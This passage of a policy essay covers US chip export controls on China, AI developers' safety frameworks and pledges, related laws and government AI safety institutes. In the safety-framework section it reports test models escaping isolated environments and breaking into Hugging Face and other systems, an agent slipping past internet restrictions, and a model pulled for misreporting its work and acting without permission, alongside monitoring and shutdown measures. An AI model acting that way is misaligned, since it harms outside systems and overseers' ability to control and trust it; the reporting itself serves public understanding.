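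The US government closed this gap in April 2025 by writing to Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. Three months later the company said the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade agreement on rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need and China dominates. Because the restriction was imposed by a letter to one company, officials could drop it without publishing a new rule. But by then the Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and sales barely resumed.

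### The AI Diffusion Rule and the H200

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have divided the world into three groups. Close allies could buy chips freely, most other countries would face limits on the total computing power they could import, and countries under arms embargoes would get nothing. The rule would also have controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same as the American reporting threshold. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said it would keep the best technology away from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partners. Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided" (Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025)).

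The Diffusion Rule gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and allied governments, and a promised replacement whose contents were unclear. The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months but had no effect.

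On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the government received 25% of the proceeds, according to JD Supra. The H200's TPP is almost seven times the H20's and more than three times the 4,800 limit, which didn't change. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. This was technically dilution, since exporters still needed a licence but had a much better chance of getting one.

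Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said that controls "should evolve with changes in technology" (ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). This argument has some merit, since Nvidia was already selling its next generation of chips, Blackwell, and a fixed limit will eventually cover ordinary equipment. But developers were still using H200-class chips to train leading models, so the change seems to go beyond keeping up with technology.

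According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the government had cleared nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but none had shipped by then. Much of the resistance to the sales came from China. In December 2025, days after Trump's announcement, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said that China was rejecting the H200. Nvidia later said it had stopped selling the chip there.

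### Remote access and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them in someone else's data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as the controls on China tightened. Since October 2023 it had been illegal to export restricted chips to a third country "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. It was unclear whether renting out the chips' computing power counted as exporting them "for" the customer. BIS had earlier advised that cloud computing was not subject to export controls because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user.

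BIS released an interim final rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It requires an exporter to get a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China or other embargoed countries. Linked data centres are counted together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several buildings. The rule also applies to chips already abroad. A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies above the limit needs its own licence, and one that was already doing so has 90 days to get one. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

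Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives about 758 chips of the H100 or H200 class. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same processing speed, so a cluster of that size would need about five months. At the same rate, reaching the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about fifteen months. A company within the limit could therefore do research, train smaller models and run a fair amount of inference, but it could not compete in the largest training runs. It could rent several clusters of 700 chips from unconnected providers, but training one model across them would be slow because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

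The limit will also become outdated, because it allows fewer chips as chips get faster. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of around 36,000, so the limit equals only about 330 of them. But better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power, which makes the limit less strict over time, as it does for compute thresholds.

The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion to China, though it exempts recipients with American headquarters. It formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule. For data centres, however, it is no lighter than the Diffusion Rule, which would have let small orders exceed twice 12 million TPP without a licence (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)).

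The new limit contrasts oddly with the H200 policy. By May, the government had approved 880,000 chips for Chinese companies to own, which would equal about 1,160 clusters at the new limit if all were H200-class. Yet another part of the government thought 758 rented chips were too many. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual way for an agency to describe its own rule.

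A scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helps explain the rule's timing. On 29 October *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset close to Huang. Megaspeed already faced allegations, which it denies, that it had helped send restricted chips to China. Huang acknowledged an affair with the executive and resigned on 12 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that other agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*). The rule came out four days after Huang resigned.

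Much of the Megaspeed story still comes from unnamed officials, and by 1 December there were no public charges or court filings (Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026)). The House had also passed a bill to control remote access before the scandal.

That bill creates a legal problem for BIS. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported the bill, apparently assuming it needed new powers from Congress, and the bill hasn't become law. Yet BIS now says that some of the renting was already illegal under the 2023 rule. If a court finds that BIS lacks the authority it claims, the rule could lose its most important part without any president reversing it.

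| Date | Step | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First limits, on speed and links between chips | Start of the controls |
| November 2022 to 2023 | Nvidia offers the A800 and H800, with slower links | Technical workaround |
| October 2023 | BIS drops the link test and adds performance density | Renewed tightening |
| From early 2024 | Nvidia sells the H20, just under the new limits | Technical workaround |
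| 2023 to 2026 | Chinese companies rent chips in Southeast Asia | Workaround through third countries |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | Renewed tightening |
| January 2025 | Checks on chip factories' customers; AI Diffusion Rule | Renewed tightening |
| April 2025 | H20 needs a licence | Renewed tightening |
| May 2025 | Government won't enforce the Diffusion Rule | Political reversal |
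| July and August 2025 | Government promises H20 licences, then takes a share of revenue | Political reversal |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | H200 sales open to case-by-case approval | Political reversal |
| November 2026 | Limits on remote access, licences for five more countries, Diffusion Rule rescinded | Renewed tightening, with one formal repeal |

### Evidence on what the controls have done

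Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken into China. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence consists of court cases, press reports and sellers' advertisements. Even 10,000 chips would be enough for nearly five clusters of the size that trained DeepSeek-V3, although smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, and scattered groups of a few hundred are less useful than one large cluster. The estimate shows that enforcement was weak, but judging the controls would require knowing how much China would have bought if sales had been legal, which the estimate doesn't cover.

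Recent claims about particular companies are even harder to interpret. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, posted in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China (Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Even if he is right, the companies might have used smuggled chips, rented ones or both, and before November the legal status of renting was at best uncertain.

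The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, expects China to rent a quarter of its AI computing capacity from foreign data centres by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, Singh reports, though the new rule may change the 2027 figure. These projections show how large the gap in the controls had become and give a rough idea of what closing it could achieve. If China lost a quarter of its capacity and replaced none of it, and its capacity otherwise doubled every year, it would return to its previous level in about five months. The effect on the best models could be larger, because the rented chips are probably better than the average chip in China.

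China still produces few AI chips compared with the number designed in America and made in Taiwan. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, but he had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and some private estimates were several times higher. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that the chips Huawei made in 2025 would have about 5% of the total computing power of Nvidia's, and that this share would fall by 2027 because Nvidia was growing faster. Whatever the exact figure, it reflects the controls on chip-making equipment and memory more than the ban on selling finished chips, which, if anything, helps Huawei by removing its strongest competitor.

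Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of about seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. A separate Epoch AI comparison found that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were about three months behind on average, but these included Western models such as Meta's Llama. Both figures are based on scores on public benchmarks, which developers may train for. According to Singh, Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, has since narrowed the gap.

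A seven-month gap doesn't show how large the gap would have been without controls. Chinese developers bought A800s and H800s legally, stockpiled chips before each new rule and learned from the outputs and published methods of American models. Running a model on a benchmark also takes much less computing power than serving hundreds of millions of customers, so a chip shortage could hurt Chinese companies badly without affecting their models' scores.

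### Did the controls buy time or speed up Chinese chip-making?

Supporters say the controls have given the United States a lead it wouldn't otherwise have, and that BIS can close gaps as it finds them. Some good evidence for this comes from the Chinese side. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. If DePue is right that Chinese companies went to such trouble to use Blackwell chips, Chinese chips must still be a poor substitute. And BIS did close the gaps involving the A800, the H20 and, at least on paper, the data centres.

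The fixes were slow, however. Chinese companies could buy the A800 and H800 for about a year and the H20 for more than a year. They kept renting chips abroad for roughly three years after the 2023 rule, and half of that time came after the government announced that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule. A lead in AI lasts months, so a year's delay in closing a gap can eliminate most of the advantage the rule was meant to provide.

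Critics, including Nvidia, say the controls mainly push China to build its own industry and shut American companies out of a large market. DeepSeek plans to train its next major model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027, Singh reports, although other large Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia's software. If Chinese chips become good enough to replace American ones, the United States will have lost its leverage as well as the sales.

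China might have turned to domestic chips even without US controls. It set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first controls, and when the United States offered the H20 and later the H200, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them. Selling more chips now therefore probably wouldn't stop that shift. The controls may still have contributed to it, because by 2025 Chinese buyers had good reason to think that any American chip they could buy might be banned a few months later. The repeated reversals may have combined the drawbacks of selling and restricting chips, since China got enough chips to continue its AI work and enough warnings to invest in alternatives.

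The controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by months, with the restrictions on equipment having a more lasting effect than those on finished chips. The delay is valuable if somebody uses the time, but it's a modest result for a policy that has taken so much effort to maintain.

### After Shenzhen

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new rule took effect. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures, but chips did not appear in the Chinese account of the meeting (Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*), and the leaders announced no agreement on them. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). China could respond to further controls by limiting rare earths, as it has before, so the two governments may yet bargain over the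 rule.

Trump told Fox News that week that he might allow Blackwell sales to China in two or three years, when Nvidia has something better. On 23 November, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang after Trump lobbied for it. The same day, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List.

Congress has been trying to take some of these decisions away from the president. By early December, leaders of both chambers had approved adding three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would ban the sale of Blackwell-class chips to China and restrict remote access to advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of exported chips. The Match Act would have the United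 States negotiate with allies over chip-making equipment and then impose controls on foreign companies. Negotiators have already softened the Match Act to let ASML and others keep servicing restricted machines in China with American permission.

A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to drop a weaker measure, which would have given American customers first claim on AI chips. The scandal has made that kind of lobbying harder. Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January, have promised investigations.

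A ban in statute would be harder to undo than anything BIS has written, because a president who wanted to sell Blackwell chips would need Congress to change the law. How much harder depends on how long the ban would last. Lau and colleagues describe the revised ban as permanent, while Eastland reports that it would last at least 18 months. If it took effect at the end of 2026 and lasted only 18 months, it would expire in mid-2028, before the end of Trump's term and before the earliest date he gave for selling Blackwell chips to China.

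## AI developers' safety frameworks and voluntary pledges

A company can change its safety framework by posting a new version on its website, whereas officials have to issue a new rule or at least write a formal letter to change the American chip controls. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published nine versions of its framework since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The first of those five removed the company's best-known promise, to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind.

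Later that year, however, Anthropic and OpenAI delayed training and held back models, even though this sometimes hurt them. A company can evidently weaken its promises and still act cautiously, so it is unclear how much the written promises ever mattered.

### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, adopted in April 2025, has a typical design. It covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each, OpenAI defines two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI tests for this during development and before release, and a model that reaches High must have protections against misuse before the public can use it. A model reaches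 Critical if, for example, it could help an expert create a dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI then requires protections even during development, and has promised to "halt further development" if it hasn't yet worked out what those protections should be.

Every step depends on OpenAI's own judgement. The company chooses the thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends protections, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

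Anthropic's chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in Anthropic and chooses some of its directors. Under the policy, the company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect but, unlike a state leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, doesn't have to give advance notice.

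METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, among the features these policies share, conditions for halting development and procedures for updating the policy, so a developer's commitment to halt usually comes with a procedure for changing it.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments at the White House. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments included having testers attack models before release, protecting model weights from theft and helping users recognise AI-generated content, but none required the companies to stop doing anything. They covered only models more powerful than the best ones of mid-2023, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

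The idea of pausing AI work entered official discussion that autumn, when the UK government recommended in its guidance for the Bletchley Park summit that companies set risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause development or deployment if they didn't have the right protections.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the Paris summit of February 2025, and four more joined later. Each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. This was stronger than anything in the White House commitments, but each company could choose its own threshold, and the choices differ a lot. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was a model that could fit two years of progress, at the 2018–2024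 rate, into one year. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical threshold is progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months.

Before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) published a report on its own progress and cited its Preparedness Framework as part of the evidence. Outside researchers have graded companies more strictly. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 pledge against a detailed rubric, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero might still guard its weights well and publish nothing about it, but outsiders then can't check whether it is keeping its pledge.

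In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks that companies had published under the Seoul pledge, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. Hardly any company had specified which capabilities would make it pause development, although this was one of the main things they had promised in Seoul. The study graded documents rather than conduct, so a company could have scored well while ignoring its framework.

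### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's original policy borrowed the idea of biosafety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level required a set of protections. If a model became dangerous enough for the next level before Anthropic had that level's protections ready, the company would pause training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

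Anthropic's 2023 promise already made an exception for emergencies, such as reckless AI development by a rogue state. In October 2024 the company added that it might lower its protections if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections.

Anthropic changed smaller promises first. In its list of versions, it admits that it finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests left out basic methods for getting the best performance from a model. It extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It dropped this promise in March 2025, less than eight weeks before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed this out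 on the day of the release. Eight days before the release, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required stopping sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

Anthropic gave a reason each time. It defended the change on insiders by arguing that people who wanted help with weapons were more likely to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards than to get a stolen copy. This is plausible, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that relaxes a rule just before it would apply has learned something or simply wants to release its model. Still, the policy did some good here. Tests suggested that Opus 4 might help novices make biological weapons, and Anthropic released it with stronger protections, as it had said it would.

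Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, in February 2026, ended the company's general promise to pause, which had lasted 29 months. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the industry list is more demanding. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, for example, the list includes making a strong argument that even attackers backed by a major government couldn't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic treats this list as a goal and says it can't commit to following it alone.

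Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. The company that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

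Two conditional promises to delay remain. Both apply only if Anthropic develops a model that could double the speed of AI progress and can't make a strong case that the model is safe. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, it will delay, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If competitors have such models, or soon will, and all of them can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If even one of these competitors can't make that case, neither promise applies. Anthropic can still choose to pause, as version 3.1 makes explicit.

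The promise about having a lead may seldom apply. Mathur notes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

GovAI, a British research organisation, concludes in its assessment *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that a company should be honest about its constraints rather than keep commitments on paper that it won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

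Anthropic is probably right that a single company's pause would do little to reduce the total risk, but that was equally true in 2023, when it made the promise partly to set an example. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company, usually because of competition. Because the promise now depends on competitors, it no longer applies in most of the cases where it would be needed. If Anthropic would have broken the original promise anyway, it is at least being more honest now.

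Anthropic also committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the dangers of its models and what it is doing about them. If it goes ahead with a risky model largely because competitors' models are just as risky, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. In April 2026 the Trust gained the power to approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers. In July the company dropped its requirement to show the full report to all staff with regular clearance and required only that at least 200 employees see it, but it also began marking what it had removed from the public version. The change to the pause commitment is a clear reversal, but the policy as a whole now gives outsiders more information than it did in 2023.

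### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, barred it from releasing a model whose risk was still above "medium" after safety measures. If the risk was still above "high", OpenAI couldn't develop the model further. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced this scale with the two thresholds and removed persuasion, such as political manipulation, from the dangers the framework covers. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), other company policies would cover persuasion.

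According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the new version also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the change didn't increase the overall risk. OpenAI would have to announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's, because OpenAI's requirements apply until a competitor does something dangerous, whereas Anthropic's promises to delay apply only if the competitive situation is favourable to begin with.

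The framework had its hardest test in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical threshold. The 2025 text required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate protections. OpenAI paused a significant amount of the work but continued some Astra training and testing that met its new security standards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical and described the safeguards it would require. It began a limited release two days later.

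Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on when the new protections became good enough, which OpenAI itself judged. The rule led the company to stop some work and strengthen its security. But OpenAI could end the halt by writing the missing standard itself, and it wrote that standard in less than a month.

On 18 August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety framework because much of it dated from 2023 and no longer suited its models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A month earlier, OpenAI models had escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release was mainly responsible. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring this model because the company had underestimated its abilities.

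The framework became partly obsolete because it dealt mainly with whether a model was safe to release, though it also required some protections inside the company. By 2026 a model could do serious harm while its developer was still testing it.

On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for safer training. They included safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI called these an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify its practices, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

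OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, is much more concrete. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. A central control system can stop research models within 35 seconds, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

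These precautions are stronger than the ones OpenAI had in July. But the document describes the company's current practices and is not the promised rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI does not seem to have published by the end of November. The document is also vague about who checks the decisions, since the Safety Advisory Group "may" review them.

Google DeepMind has made fewer firm promises, so it has had fewer to withdraw. Its framework defines "critical capability levels" that are similar to OpenAI's thresholds. In February 2025, a year before Anthropic's change, Google described some of the protections as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on what others did. The following month it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, then published a short one about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused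 it of breaking its Seoul pledge. Google denied this, and no further action followed because the pledge had no enforcement procedure.

### Why companies held back in 2026

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar break-ins at targets other than Hugging Face during tests of models from Anthropic, Meta and Google. Google disclosed its own only after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*. All four companies had published safety frameworks, which did not prevent the break-ins but may have influenced what the companies did next.

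In August OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It told reporters that it was raising its standards generally, not just responding to the break-in, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Astra was approaching the Critical threshold at the time, which probably contributed to the decision. Without the break-in, though, OpenAI might well have continued to underestimate its research models. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers, which suggests that the changes were more than a public relations exercise.

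On 20 September an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) found a gap in its training environment's internet restrictions and sent a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's new monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, 日本時事新聞 reports. But OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work, although its August rules required staff to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. The incident caused this pause, but without the new monitoring OpenAI might not have discovered the incident so quickly.

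A week after the incident, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes *The Wall Street Journal* as reporting that OpenAI did so because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and sometimes went ahead with tasks without permission. Deception isn't one of the three dangers in OpenAI's framework, although it matters for the safeguards that a model with dangerous abilities needs. Sam Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. If so, OpenAI might have cancelled it even if it had no safety framework.

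Anthropic's measures that autumn are harder to attribute to an incident. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in late November, Amodei (2026) says that they have begun work and announces that Anthropic will delay initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Mathur reports that Amodei denied that any safety or security incident caused the delay. Anthropic wanted to protect its model weights better and make its models behave more reliably, and it was moving more than 100 additional employees to this work.

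The delay is more impressive because Anthropic had just gone public, and investors generally dislike delays. Six weeks is also a substantial part of a lead of a few months. But smaller research projects continued, and the company had announced two improved models on 9 November, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress on safety was unsatisfactory in January. That decision will be a better test of his intentions, because competitors may have narrowed the lead by then.

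Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop more powerful ones, so that researchers can examine it first. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* presents this as a firm plan, while Sambad English describes it as an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as Anthropic's voluntary one. The difference makes sense if he fears losing ground to competitors who don't wait at all.

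In an essay marking ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, OpenAI said that its September pause hurt its competitive position and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow similar standards (The Free Press Journal, *ChatGPT Turns 4*, 2026). Shared rules would reduce that harm.

### Turning pledges into law

California's SB 53 was the first American law to make large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The largest developers could easily afford that, but a lawsuit from the state's attorney general would embarrass them and might produce evidence for other cases.

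The law allows a developer to weaken its framework, but the developer must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Suppose a framework bars the release of any model that can break into power stations without human supervision. Releasing such a model would break the law, but the developer could legally delete the clause first, release the model, and explain the deletion up to 30 days after making it. New York's RAISE Act will create similar duties.

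The European rules are less permissive. The EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's requirements for the most powerful models. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act applies either way, so companies that don't sign have to show that they comply by other means. Signatories must keep a framework that is at least "state of the art". They can rewrite it, but they have to record what changed and why, and give the Commission the new version within five business days. A company that removed a protection its competitors still used would have trouble arguing that its framework was state of the art, though that standard might fall if all of them removed the protection.

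| Instrument | Main duty | If the company rewrites its framework | Legal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own policy | Follow the current version | Board approves it after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes it by the day it takes effect | None |
| California SB 53 | Write, publish and follow a framework | Company publishes the text and its reasons within 30 days of a material change | Up to $1 million per violation |
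| EU Code of Practice | Keep a framework that is at least state of the art | Company explains the change and sends the new version to the Commission within five business days | Fines under the AI Act |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal restriction | None |

It also matters which document the law covers. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European requirements. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal compliance. According to OpenAI's new document, the company's Preparedness Framework will continue to cover practices that go beyond current law. OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical threshold may therefore have no direct legal force unless the *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats it. Breaking such a promise could still violate SB 53's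 ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Companies may also be able to meet much of the law's requirements through paperwork alone. In November, METR (2025) published a safety framework template with example text and blanks, based mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53. METR warned that it did not consider the template state of the art or believe that it reduced risks to acceptable levels.

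Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, so a company is no longer the only judge of whether it has followed its framework. This addresses the weakness that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 pledges, where nobody outside the companies could check the most important claims. But auditors who compare a company's conduct with its framework may find that it complies fully even if the framework is very weak.

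The federal government has gone back to voluntary pledges. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court. It includes more outside checking than the 2023 commitments did, which could make broken promises easier to detect.

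Amodei signed the accord for Anthropic and two months later proposed much stronger oversight. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test advanced models, and regulators could block their training or release. A company could then no longer allow itself to continue by rewriting its own policy.

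## Government AI safety institutes

Amodei's proposal would need government testers who understand advanced models. The British and American safety institutes test such models, and both still exist. The British institute has grown. The American one has been renamed twice, has no permanent director and stopped publishing its test results in June 2026.

Each institute's duties, budget, staff, access to models before release, and publications matter more than the new names, as does whether anyone with power acts on its findings. The new names attracted most of the attention, but they are a poor guide to what changed.

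### The American centre up to 2025

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST has no authority over AI companies, so the institute depended on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024. Late that year the institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and published the results.

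The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute two days after Executive Order 14110, but it survived when Trump rescinded the order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," although the institute had never had the power to impose limits on anyone. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, its main tasks stayed much the same: evaluating models, making voluntary agreements with companies and writing security guidance.

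The centre did start paying more attention to China. In September 2025 it reported that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them. NIST also lists an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro from April 2026. But the centre has reportedly stopped publishing findings on whether Chinese models manipulate content, which Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, complained about in a letter to the Commerce Department (Khanna (2026)).

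### What happened in 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, became the centre's director, but he held the post for only four days. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed him, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that officials acted once they realised he had worked at Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports instead that the Commerce Department chose someone else, Chris Fall, while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities. Under either account, no law prevented the change.

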